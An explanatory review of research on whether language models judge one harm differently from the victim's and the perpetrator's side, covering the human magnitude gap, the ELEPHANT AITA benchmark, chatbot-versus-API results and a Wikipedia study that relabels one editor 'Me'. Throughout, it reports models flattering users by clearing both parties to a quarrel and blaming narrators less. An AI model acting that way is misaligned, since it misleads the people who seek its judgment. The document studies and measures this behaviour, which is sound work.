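# Whether language models judge the same harm differently from the victim's and the perpetrator's side

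## The question and the human findings behind it

People who suffer a harm tend to describe it as more serious than the people who caused it do. Psychologists have found this difference among couples, friends and schoolchildren, and it shows up even in very small harms. Suppose one colleague borrows another's mug, knocks it off a desk and breaks it. They agree on how it broke, but the owner considers it more serious. The borrower says briefly that the desk was crowded, their elbow hit the mug, and they apologized and offered to buy a new one. The owner's account covers a longer period and includes that the mug was a present, the borrower never asked to use it, other things have come back from that desk damaged, and the shop no longer sells that mug.

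The question is whether a language model judges the same broken mug differently depending on which colleague tells the story or which colleague's role the model plays. It might, because language models learn from human writing in which both victims and perpetrators tell their stories, and developers then adjust the models towards answers that people like. Either step could pass on the human tendency to judge a harm differently from each side. Its verdict could favour the victim or whoever is speaking, and these two biases can look alike at first. Research on people provides concepts for telling them apart, and it also shows that some effects shrink when measured more closely.

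### Two accounts of one wrong

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister called the difference the magnitude gap in his 1997 book *Evil*, according to the blog essay *a look at science of evil* (2019). In the central experiment, reported in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman asked people for true stories about a time when somebody angered them and a time when they angered somebody else. Peters (2023), in *The Victim & Offender Magnitude Gap*, a master's thesis that reviews 21 articles on the subject, reports that 63 people supplied 55 victim stories and 58 perpetrator stories, and that two coders analysed their content.

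In their stories, perpetrators generally presented what they had done as meaningful and understandable, while victims presented it as arbitrary or gratuitous. Victims' accounts covered a long period and included continuing harm, loss and grievance, whereas perpetrators described a single episode that was over. Baumeister and his co-authors suggested that a quarrel might develop from this difference when a victim silently endures several provocations and finally responds to all of them. The perpetrator, who has noticed only the last one, sees an unjustified overreaction.

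Since the same people wrote both kinds of story, the difference is unlikely to come from one group being touchier or more callous than the other. But the stories described different events, and people may pick a grave case when asked to remember being hurt and a trivial one when asked to remember hurting someone. Kearns and Fincham (2005), as summarised by Peters, checked for this in a study of 117 people by coding the type of offence. The types did not differ between victim and perpetrator stories, yet perpetrators still added details that made the offence look smaller and victims still exaggerated it. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) collected one story of each kind from 112 children between preschool and tenth grade. The stories were equally long and detailed and described similar harms, but the children's moral judgments differed with the role they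 had played. These findings make it less likely that the choice of events explains the difference, but they don't rule it out, because two offences of the same type, such as two broken promises, can still differ a great deal in how much harm they do.

Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) held the events constant in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*. Their participants read a story while identifying with its victim or its perpetrator, then retold it in their own words, alongside a control group. Peters reports that the three studies had 50, 30 and 87 participants. In the second, participants told the story twice, three to five days apart. In the third, the researchers told some participants to be as accurate as they could.

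In all three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and significantly more than the control group did. They did this mostly by leaving things out. Perpetrators embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts, and omitted facts that suggested the offence was severe or that they were responsible. Victims emphasized details that made the offence severe and played down anything good the perpetrator had done.

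This result matters for testing models because the owner's and the borrower's own accounts of the mug contain different facts. A model that judges the two accounts differently may be responding sensibly to those facts. A fair test is a *perspective swap*, which presents the same events twice and changes only who tells them or whose role the model takes.

### How firm the gap is

Peters's review found that the gap between victims and perpetrators appeared consistently in studies of people's own memories. Results were mixed in studies that asked all participants to imagine a role in the same invented scenario.

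In *Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?*, McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022) used both imagined scenarios and participants' memories of their own experiences. Peters puts the sample at 1,371 people. In the imagined scenarios, participants on the victim's side saw more intent to harm than those on the perpetrator's side, but the two groups rated the actual harm the same. When participants recalled their own experiences, victims reported more intent and more harm than perpetrators did.

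In *Do You Feel the Same?*, Frisch, Kneer and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 950 people across three experiments to imagine being the perpetrator, the victim or a bystander. The scenarios compared an unlucky actor who harms someone with a lucky one who acts in exactly the same state of mind but harms nobody. People blame the unlucky actor more, and the researchers expected this effect to be strongest in victims and weakest in perpetrators, but it was highly similar in all three roles. The role did affect how participants wanted to deal with the other party afterwards, with the outcome influencing victims' wish for control and for closeness more than perpetrators'. The experiments tested how much weight people give to an outcome, which is a narrower question than the magnitude gap, but they show that assigning someone a role can leave their moral judgment largely unchanged.

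One explanation is that an imagined role is too weak a stimulus. In the last of four studies that Peters describes, Adams and Inesi avoided this problem by staging a real but minor wrong. They brought in 32 people in pairs and gave one member of each pair the chance to make the other complete an unenjoyable survey. The other members attributed more harmful intent to the choice than the choosers did. Both sides were judging the same event, but the sample was very small and the study measured intent, not severity. Another explanation is that some of the gap in people's memories comes from which memories they select. The two explanations could both be true, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes.

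The gap can also reverse. Feeney and Hill studied 107 couples and found that partners who had done wrong estimated more damage to the other's well-being than the other reported. Kowalski and colleagues studied seven kinds of unpleasant behaviour in 245 people and found a wider gap for betrayal, lying, teasing and arrogance than for the rest. An average over many kinds of offence can therefore hide these differences.

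The cause of the gap is less settled. One explanation is that perpetrators want to keep a decent picture of themselves, while victims want sympathy or compensation. Another is that the two sides remember the harm differently. Peters cites Kraft's work on the hearings in South Africa after apartheid, where offenders could win release from prison by telling everything they knew, but still could not recall much that their victims remembered in detail. A third explanation, which Frisch and colleagues discuss, is that people know their own intentions and give them great weight when judging themselves, but judge others by their actions and the results.

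None of the three applies easily to a language model asked about somebody else's mug. The model has no reputation at stake in the quarrel, did not see the mug fall, and knows only what the text says about each colleague's reasons. If its verdict still depends on who tells the story, the cause must be the wording of the account or something the model learned in training. A second line of human research is more relevant when a model is asked to account for damage it did itself.

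### Explaining one's own conduct

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed what became known as the actor–observer asymmetry: people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's conduct by character or ability. A borrower who breaks something blames the crowded desk, while everyone else says the borrower is clumsy. The asymmetry differs from the magnitude gap, which is about how serious a harm is judged to be rather than what caused it. The observer in the asymmetry can be any onlooker, not just the victim.

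Psychologists treated the asymmetry as established for decades. In 2006, Bertram Malle pooled the published research in a meta-analysis and found almost no average effect. After corrections for possible publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the average was zero. Researchers had kept citing a handful of supportive studies, including two from 1973, while textbooks left out a large number that found no effect or the opposite one.

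However, the average hid two opposite tendencies, which cancelled when pooled. The asymmetry held for negative events but reversed for positive ones, where people credited their own successes to themselves and other people's to their situation. This pattern looks more like self-protection than a difference in vantage point, which ought to work the same way for good and bad events. Harms are negative events, so the result for negative events is the relevant one here. An experiment on a model could easily miss such an asymmetry if it mixed successes with failures and reported one average.

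### Measuring the asymmetry

A definition has to work for people and machines alike. Take one fixed act and a scale on which higher numbers are worse for the perpetrator. Let *V* be the rating from the victim's side, *P* the rating from the perpetrator's side, and *N* the neutral baseline, meaning the rating a judge gives when no party to the events is the narrator, the user or the judge itself. The role-dependent asymmetry is

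*A* = *V* − *P* = (*V* − *N*) + (*N* − *P*).

The first bracket is the shift on the victim's side, and the second is the shift on the perpetrator's side. A positive *A* is the magnitude gap or something like it, and the couples who overestimated the damage they had done would produce a negative *A*. A *perspective-invariant* judge gives the same rating whoever tells the story. Language models can answer the same text differently between runs, so for them each letter must be an average over repeated runs.

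The split matters because the same total can arise in different ways. Suppose a model rates the harm of the broken mug 7 out of 10 when the owner tells the story and 3 when the borrower does, so that *A* is 4. If the neutral baseline is 5, each teller moved the rating 2 points in their own favor. If the baseline is 3, the borrower's version changed nothing and the whole asymmetry comes from the owner's. If it is 7, the whole asymmetry comes from the borrower's version, which lowered the rating by 4 points.

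Human studies with a third group have produced conflicting results on how much each side shifts. In Stillwell and Baumeister's experiments, victims and perpetrators departed from the control group by about the same amount, although the researchers measured distortions in a retelling, not ratings. In another study that Peters reviews, 408 people recalled intentional harms they had committed, suffered or witnessed. Witnesses' and victims' memories had higher severity ratings than perpetrators' did, which puts more of the shift on the perpetrator's side. But the groups again recalled different events, and people may remember witnessing only the striking ones.

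When the owner of the mug tells the story, the victim is also the narrator. A language model's high harm rating may then come from sympathy for the victim. It may equally come from a *narrator-favouring effect*, a tendency to judge whoever tells the story more kindly. This effect would raise the rating when the victim narrates and lower it when the perpetrator does. In the invented ratings below, three models agree completely on the neutral account and on the owner's.

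| Who tells the story | Model that favours the narrator | Model moved by the victim's own voice | Model moved by any first-person account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (neutral account) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Owner of the mug (victim) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Borrower (perpetrator) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Colleague who saw it (bystander) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Asymmetry, *V* − *P* | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who compared only the neutral account with the owner's would see the score rise from 5 to 7 in every column and might conclude that all three models sympathize with victims. The borrower's version shows that the first model sides with whoever is speaking, since its score drops to 3 when the perpetrator tells the story. The owner's account also differs from the neutral one in two ways, because it is told in the first person and the speaker is the injured party. The bystander's version separates these two changes. A bystander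 also says "I" but has no stake in the verdict, so a rise in that row must come from the first-person telling itself.

The neutral account cannot reveal a constant bias toward victims. A model with such a bias that rated the mug 7 in all four versions would show no asymmetry and no shift. Detecting the bias requires a comparison with something outside the model, such as the ratings of uninvolved people.

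### Where the model stands and what it rates

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. In the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next piece in a vast body of writing. That writing includes confessions, complaints, court reports and advice columns, so this is where the model would most likely learn how victims and perpetrators describe harm. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it then learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In *preference training*, which follows, developers adjust the model towards answers preferred by human raters or by a reward model, a second program that predicts the raters' choices. A difference in how the model judges the same harm from each side could arise at any of these stages, though the first would more naturally teach it how injured people talk and the last how to please the person asking.

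The model can have several roles in relation to a harm. As an outside judge, it reads about two colleagues and rates what one did to the other. As an adviser, it answers a user who is one of the two. The user is then also the narrator, so favouring the narrator can become *moral sycophancy*, in which the model tells each party to a quarrel that they are not at fault. A researcher can also tell the model to play the owner or the borrower. Finally, the model may itself have caused the harm. Many models now run as agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and an agent that has deleted the wrong folder may have to explain why. Where an agent can also be wronged and can retaliate, a conflict could escalate if the agent rates harm done to it as worse than the same harm it does to others.

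The same numbers mean different things depending on whether the model is playing one of the people involved or judging from outside. A model that plays the owner and calls the broken mug an outrage may be portraying owners well, as a novelist would. If it used the same word as an outside judge, it would be giving a verdict that the borrower could reasonably contest.

Studies also differ in what they ask the model to rate. *Severity* is how bad the harm was. *Blame* is how far a party was at fault, and it may also fall on the victim, such as an owner who left the mug at the edge of the desk. *Cause* is what brought the harm about, especially whether it was somebody's character or ability or the circumstances. One judgment can change while another stays the same, as with McCarthy and colleagues' participants, who disagreed about intent but agreed on the damage. A model might likewise rate the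 severity of the damage to the mug as 6 whoever tells the story, but find the borrower careless in the owner's version and unlucky in the borrower's.

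## The same quarrel told by each party

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually give only their own side. This leaves room for moral sycophancy, in which the model favors whichever party is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering several ways models flatter users, tests for this with 1,591 quarrels, each told by both parties. On average, the eleven models tested cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs.

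### Turning one story into two

The quarrels come from "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were at fault. The two main verdicts are NTA, "not the asshole", and YTA, "you're the asshole". Cheng and colleagues sampled 2,000 posts that readers had judged NTA. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong, and then to write a flipped version of each, told from that person's point of view.

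In the original version of one pair, a man asks whether he was wrong to stop sharing his phone's location with a jealous girlfriend. In the flipped version, the girlfriend asks whether she was wrong to want him to keep sharing it. In another pair, an aunt asks about giving her niece no money for graduation, and the niece asks about feeling disappointed and undervalued after three weeks at her aunt's house.

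The second pair shows a weakness in the design. The aunt asks about withholding a gift, while the niece asks about a feeling. In a strict perspective swap, both would ask about the same act, but these pairs share only the quarrel. A careful judge could clear both women without contradiction, because an aunt may owe her niece nothing and the niece may still be blameless for her disappointment. AITA readers can answer "no assholes here" in such cases, but the test allows only NTA or YTA. Selecting posts with a clear wrongdoer should make these cases rarer, but it did not exclude this one.

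### Working out the score

The model sees each post in a separate prompt, with an instruction to answer only YTA or NTA. The moral sycophancy score is the share of pairs in which it answers NTA both times:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*(*pᵢ*) × *s*(*pᵢ*′)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *pᵢ* is an original post and *pᵢ*′ is its flipped version. The function *s* equals 1 if the model answers NTA and 0 otherwise.

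Suppose the borrower took the mug without asking, broke it and refused to replace it. The owner asks, "AITA for telling my colleague to stay away from my desk?" The borrower asks, "AITA for not replacing a mug that somebody left on a crowded desk?" If the model answers NTA to both, the pair contributes 1 × 1 = 1. If it clears only the owner, the pair contributes 1 × 0 = 0, and the pair also contributes 0 if the model clears only the borrower or neither of them. A model that cleared both narrators in four pairs out of ten would score 0.4.

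A reply without a valid verdict also counts as 0. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues describe the score as a conservative lower bound.

### Eleven models

The researchers ran the models between March and September 2025. Scores ranged from 0.15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.68 for Llama-3-8B. The second column of the table gives each score as a percentage, and the columns after it give the other possible outcomes.

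| Model | Clears both (the score) | Blames only the wrongdoer | Blames only the wronged party | Blames both | No valid verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 27% | 3% | 4% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 41% | 16% | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 73% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 56% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 6% | 36% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 56% | 8% | 28% | 6% | 2% |
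| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 67% | 11% | 7% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 20% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 5% | 16% | 2% | 10% |
| Average | 48% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

Claude and Gemini share the lowest score for different reasons. Claude gave no valid verdict on at least one post in about half of the pairs. When it gave valid verdicts on both posts, it cleared both narrators about 31% of the time, so its true rate may be roughly double its score. Gemini nearly always answered, and its score is low partly because it blamed both narrators in 27% of pairs, far more often than any other model. GPT-5 scored slightly worse than either but agreed with the forum much more often, blaming only the wrongdoer in 73% of pairs.

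Tossing a coin for every verdict would score 0.25 without favouring either party, so a score near 0.25 means little without the other columns. Qwen had the strangest results. It cleared the wrongdoer in every pair when the wrongdoer told the story, but cleared the wronged party in only 62%. A general tendency to side with the narrator cannot explain that difference. One possible cause is that people wrote the original posts and GPT-4o wrote the flipped ones. Cheng and colleagues raise this possibility because the models were also more supportive of the flipped narrators than of the original ones in longer replies.

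### What a double acquittal leaves open

The score measures how much a model favours the narrator. It is almost useless for detecting a bias towards victims, because the person harmed is in the right in every pair. A model that always sided with the victim would clear the mug's owner, blame the borrower and score a perfect 0. GPT-5's 73% could reflect good judgment, a bias towards victims or some of each. Separating them would require quarrels in which the person harmed was also the one at fault.

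The score also doesn't measure how serious the model considered the harm. A model that rated the broken mug 7 for the owner and 3 for the borrower would still score 0 on the pair if it cleared the owner and blamed the borrower. Another model might rate the damage 5 both times but get the worst possible score because it cleared both narrators, finding the owner's anger reasonable and the borrower merely unlucky.

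The flipped posts have no human benchmark either, since the forum's readers voted only on the originals. Cheng and colleagues argue that people would endorse only one side of such a conflict, whatever their moral norms, which is plausible if they have heard both sides. But the model judges each post without seeing the other, and readers who saw only the borrower's version might have cleared the borrower too. The 48% therefore shows that models give incompatible verdicts in many quarrels, but not that they do so more often than people would under the same conditions.

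### Longer replies

Few people ask a chatbot for a one-word verdict, so the researchers also let the models answer freely. GPT-4o then checked whether each reply validated the user's feelings, was indirect (making suggestions instead of saying plainly what was right or what to do), and accepted the user's framing of the problem. On average, the models validated both narrators in 60% of pairs, were indirect with both in 41%, and accepted both framings in 76%. GPT-5 accepted both framings in 81% of pairs, despite its fairly low verdict score.

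These figures are weaker evidence of a double standard than the verdicts, because an adviser can comfort both people after a quarrel without contradiction. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, criticizes the three measures for counting warmth as sycophancy and describes the paired verdicts as the more direct test of whether a model sides with the user.

The automated judge may be unreliable too. In the original validation, it matched the majority of three expert annotators on at least 83% of examples. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the check on newer models' replies to AITA posts. Where their two annotators agreed, the judge matched them on only 64% to 73% of replies, depending on the feature. On framing, the judge flagged 52% of these replies and the annotators flagged 30%. The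 verdict score avoids this problem because it needs no judge.

### Facts lost in the rewriting

The verdict score depends on how well GPT-4o rewrote the posts. In one original, a man describes his mother-in-law screaming at his wife until she took their crying baby out of the car seat on a highway. In the flipped version, the mother-in-law asks whether she was wrong to yell at a son-in-law who did nothing to calm the baby and got angry at her daughter for trying. She leaves out the car seat, the most serious part of the story.

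Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful posts, the measured rate of moral sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Some of the apparent sycophancy was therefore a reasonable response to incomplete stories, since a model cannot blame a narrator for something the post leaves out.

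The lost details are clearly a flaw in a test of whether a model is perspective-invariant, because the two versions no longer describe the same events. But real wrongdoers also leave things out, as Stillwell and Baumeister's participants did when they took the perpetrator's side. A chatbot that hears only from the borrower will probably get a version with similar gaps, so the higher figure may be closer to what happens in practice. It is only a rough guide, though, because GPT-4o may not drop the same facts that a person defending themselves would.

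A further source of doubt is the published instruction to GPT-4o, which is to change "Am I the asshole" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" In most of the published examples, the wrongdoer instead asks about their own conduct, as the test requires. But in any post that followed the instruction literally, NTA would clear the other person, so the benchmark would count a consistent pair of verdicts as sycophantic.

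Wang also changed the prompt and found further evidence that the model sided with narrators, particularly when it was already uncertain. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.49, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not, scored 0.66. The written reasoning suggested that the same one-word verdict could result from different kinds of behaviour.

A second test in the original study avoids some of these problems. Cheng and colleagues took 858 scenarios in which someone breaks a cultural norm, such as one about greetings or gifts, from a dataset covering 75 countries. For each scenario, they had a model write one prompt from the perspective of the person who broke the norm and one from the perspective of someone offended by it. Both narrators describe the same act and ask whether they are right, so these pairs are closer to a strict perspective swap than the AITA pairs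 are.

On average, the eleven models agreed with both narrators in about 34% of pairs. Their ranking differed greatly from the one on the AITA pairs. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 65% to 11%, while Gemini rose from 15% to 49% and GPT-5 from 22% to 43%. Claude was again lowest, at 10%. Models therefore also tell both sides they are right outside the AITA pairs, but a model's score on one set of quarrels does not reliably predict its score on another.

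### Attempts to lower the score

Models may favour the user because the user is the one asking. Cheng and colleagues tested this by rewriting the posts in the third person, so that "I" became "someone" or "he". The average verdict score barely changed, rising from 0.48 to 0.54 rather than falling. It increased for eight models and decreased for three. Qwen's score went from 0.62 to 0.98, while Mistral-Small-24B's fell from 0.67 to 0.49.

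One reason may be that the models still guessed who was asking. When a post asked whether "this person" was wrong to refuse to take a friend's photographs, Claude replied that "you" had no obligation to take them. The other likely reason is that changing the pronoun doesn't change which facts the narrator chose to include. The borrower's story still emphasizes the crowded desk, whether it begins with "I" or "he". The rewriting had a larger effect on the longer replies, reducing the share of pairs in which models validated both narrators from 60% to 33%. Removing the "I" seems to have made the models less warm without making their verdicts more consistent.

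The researchers also tried changing the models themselves. One method, inference-time intervention, adjusted the models' internal activity as they wrote, to make their answers more truthful. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score only from 0.67 to 0.62. The smaller Llama-3-8B appeared to improve to 0.25, but it gave no valid verdict in 75% of pairs.

The researchers also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on matched better and worse replies, to make four versions of Llama-3-8B less sycophantic in their longer replies. Three failed to give valid verdicts in at least 75% of pairs, so their very low scores are meaningless. The fourth, trained to be more direct, cleared both narrators in 75% of pairs, more than the original model did.

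Training aimed at the verdicts worked better. The researchers took everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and had GPT-4o write a prompt defending each action. They trained Llama-3-8B to say yes to the action that fitted a chosen value and no to the other. The model's score fell from 0.69 to 0.59 when the value was honesty, 0.41 for trust, 0.40 for self-expression and 0.23 for responsibility. Each version needed only a few hundred examples. However, the method limits the model to yes-or-no answers, and the score would also fall if the model had just become more likely to blame every narrator.

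### Newer models and chat websites

Most of these tests used an API, which lets software developers send prompts directly to a model. The public mostly uses chat websites and apps, where the company may add hidden instructions, memory and other features. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters tested four newer models both ways on 1,000 of the flipped pairs. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

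| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the website cleared both narrators about twice as often as the API did. DeepSeek's website cleared both less often than its API, and the gap was even wider. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers submitted every post to each website three times, in separate conversations, and got the same classification all three times for 91% of pairs. Only 16 of 19,000 pairs lacked a valid verdict, so missing verdicts did not make these figures artificially low, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

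The newer models were not generally better than those of 2025. Through the API, ChatGPT-5.3 performed about as well as GPT-5, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse than DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is rough because the newer study used only a sample of the pairs.

Klem and Peters could not determine which feature of the websites caused the differences. They suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive may explain the higher rates, and that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China. The cultural explanation is hard to accept, because the same Chinese company provides both the API and the website.

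Hidden instructions are a plausible cause, based on an experiment with a single model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran all 1,591 pairs on GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. With no added instructions, the model cleared both narrators in 25% of pairs. The rate rose to 41% with a prompt to be supportive and gentle in its criticism, and to 63% with a prompt that put agreement ahead of accuracy. An instruction to be objective lowered the rate only to 19%.

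The user's wording can have a similar effect. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine models on AITA posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and added a line to each post to change its tone. Several models cleared the poster more often when the poster asked for reassurance or sounded distressed, although the facts were the same.

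## Labelling one speaker "Me" in an unchanged transcript

When GPT-4o rewrites a quarrel from the other side, it also changes some of the facts. Farzi, Dietz and Carton avoided this problem in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* by leaving the quarrel as it was. They took written arguments between Wikipedia editors, replaced one editor's username with "Me", and asked four language models whose behaviour was worse. When everyone had a username, the models picked the editor who had made a personal attack in 66.7% of cases, but this fell to 58.5% when that editor was "Me".

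### The transcripts and the questions

The arguments come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) collected conversations that start politely, half of which end with one participant attacking another. A program found likely cases, and the researchers kept those that all three annotators judged to end in a personal attack. They defined this as a rude, insulting or disrespectful comment about a person or their work. According to the *Supplementary Material* (2018), a majority vote would have let in too many ambiguous comments. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) expanded the collection to 4,188 conversations. Farzi and colleagues used only conversations with exactly one attack, which was always the last comment. These had two to nine speakers, typically three.

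Suppose an editor called Larkspur asks why someone removed a bridge's opening date from an article. Another editor, Tolman, replies that the date came from a tourist leaflet. A third, Quill, suggests checking the local newspaper. Larkspur then tells Tolman that only an idiot needs a newspaper to date a bridge.

Larkspur is the attacker. The experiment would use four versions of this transcript. One keeps all the usernames and is the neutral baseline. In each of the other three, "Me" replaces a different editor's username, both next to their comments and in the list of possible answers. The comments stay the same.

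For each version, the researchers asked three questions in separate prompts: whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made a personal attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. They also repeated everything with the last comment removed, so the prompts contained only the polite part of the conversation, but the models still had to name an attacker.

The collection records who made the attack, but not who deserved more blame. Farzi and colleagues therefore used the attacker as a stand-in for the person more to blame, and counted a verdict as aligned if it blamed the attacker.

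### A large effect on blame and almost none on detection

The table gives the share of answers that named the attacker or, for the last question, said there was an attack. The range is the score when a non-attacker is labelled "Me" minus the score when the attacker is labelled "Me".

| Question | Attack shown | Neutral names | Attacker is "Me" | Non-attacker is "Me" | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
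| Whose behaviour was worse? | Yes | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 12.0 |
| Whose behaviour was worse? | No | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% | 16.5 |
| Who made the attack? | Yes | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 6.5 |
| Who made the attack? | No | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% | 8.5 |
| Was there an attack? | Yes | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% | 1.2 |
| Was there an attack? | No | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% | −0.5 |

The range is similar to the role-dependent asymmetry *A*, except that the non-attackers include onlookers like Quill as well as the person attacked. For blame with the attack shown, the 12-point range combines a rise of 3.8 points above the neutral baseline and a fall of 8.2 points below it. Sympathy for victims cannot explain this, because changing the label does not change who insulted whom, and a model that responded only to who was harmed would blame Larkspur equally often in all four versions. The shift is therefore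 evidence of a narrator-favouring effect.

The label barely affected whether the models detected an attack. But even when the attack was shown and the models detected it, calling the attacker "Me" reduced blame from 67.7% to 57.7%. The models could recognise that the conversation ended in an attack and still decide that somebody else had behaved worse.

Farzi and colleagues say the contrast arises because blame is more subjective than detection. But the questions also differ in that a model can answer the detection question yes or no without accusing anyone by name. Identifying the attacker is a factual task too, yet the label affected it by 6.5 points. Subjectivity probably still plays some part, because labelling the attacker "Me" lowered Qwen2.5-7B's correct identification by 5 points and its blame by 18.

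Hiding the attack increased the effect on blame, probably because the remaining comments gave the models little evidence to judge by. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern when a user disagreed with a model's verdict on a short moral story. A fairly confident objection changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the model's answers were already divided than when they were unanimous.

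The scores with the attack hidden are hard to interpret on their own. A 29.7% detection rate is not a poor result, because "no" correctly describes what the model can see. The 48.2% score for blame is above the 36.1% expected from guessing at random among all the speakers, but slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the first two. The second comparison matters because Zhang and colleagues selected conversations in which the attacker was one of the first two speakers.

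Farzi and colleagues also found that 26.8% of initially aligned blame verdicts changed when the attacker was relabelled "Me" with the attack shown, and 40.6% changed with it hidden. These rates overstate the bias because the models' answers vary from run to run. The same relabelling also changed 17.1% of "yes" answers about a hidden attack, although the average detection rate hardly moved.

### Differences between the four models

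The models differ greatly, which the pooled range of 12 points does not show. The next table gives their blame results with the attack shown. The last column is the false accusation rate, which is how often a model blamed "Me" when "Me" was not the attacker.

| Model | Neutral names | Attacker is "Me" | Non-attacker is "Me" | Range (points) | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 42.8% | 72.9% | 30.1 | 9.9% |
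| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 45.2% | 73.6% | 28.4 | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 5.0 | 21.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 77.9% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 1.0 | 13.8% |

Llama and Qwen strongly favoured the narrator, while gpt-4.1-mini showed almost no average shift between perspectives. The plain average of the four ranges is about 16 points, so the pooled figure evidently does not weight the models equally.

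With neutral names, Llama blamed a non-attacker in about 38% of cases, so in a typical conversation with two non-attackers, each would be blamed roughly 19% of the time. Llama blamed an innocent "Me" only 9.9% of the time, about half as often. The same calculation gives expected rates of about 18% for Qwen, 20% for Mistral and 11% for gpt-4.1-mini. Qwen also blamed innocent narrators less often than expected, but Mistral and gpt-4.1-mini did not. Mistral's many false accusations seem to come from generally poor judgment rather than a bias against the narrator.

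Llama also accounted for most of the average effect on identifying the attacker. With the attack shown, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 52.1% when the attacker was labelled "Me", while Mistral's and gpt-4.1-mini's rose slightly.

### Why an innocent narrator seems to improve the verdict

The models blamed the attacker more often when somebody else was labelled "Me". Farzi and colleagues argue that most of this gain comes from eliminating one possible answer, rather than from seeing the quarrel from an innocent person's side. If only Larkspur and Tolman are arguing and the model avoids blaming "Me", labelling Tolman "Me" leaves only Larkspur to blame, so the model gets the expected answer without understanding the quarrel any better.

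Suppose a model blames the attacker 60% of the time under neutral names and divides the other 40% evenly among the remaining speakers. Suppose also that it never blames a speaker labelled "Me", and that this speaker's share goes to the others in proportion to their existing shares. Labelling a non-attacker "Me" then raises the attacker's share from 60% to 100% with two speakers, 75% with three and 65% with six.

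The results followed this pattern. With the attack shown, the gain over neutral names fell from 13.1 points with two speakers to −0.7 with six. With the attack hidden, it fell from 16.2 points to 1.1. If the label had improved the models' understanding of the conversation, it is not obvious why the gain would disappear with more speakers.

The chart's caption may name the wrong question for these figures. According to the caption, they concern identifying the attacker, but the overall gain on that question was zero when the attack was shown, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 13.1 points in two-person conversations and almost no loss in larger ones. The figures might instead describe blame, where the overall gain was 3.8 points.

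Elimination may also explain why models blame the attacker much less often when the attacker is labelled "Me", but only slightly more often when someone else is. In the example, a model that never blames "Me" loses the attacker's whole 60% when the attacker is the narrator, however many people are speaking. When someone else is the narrator, it can redistribute only that person's smaller share.

### What the label isolates

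This is a much stricter perspective swap than the rewritten AITA pairs, because the model always sees exactly what both sides wrote. It is also less realistic, since a real Larkspur asking a chatbot about the argument might not mention the word "idiot".

The swap also changes slightly more than who the narrator is. "Me" is the last possible answer in both published example prompts that contain it, and in one of them this moves the attacker from last place to first. If the other prompts follow the same order, a model that prefers the first answer would appear to protect the narrator. "Me" is also an odd name in a list of usernames. Replacing an editor's name with an equally short, neutral word would have shown whether this matters.

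It is unclear whom the models took "Me" to be. The natural reading is the user, but a model asked to complete the answer might take the word to mean itself. That could affect its judgement, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that many models score work higher when it is labelled as their own, whoever produced it.

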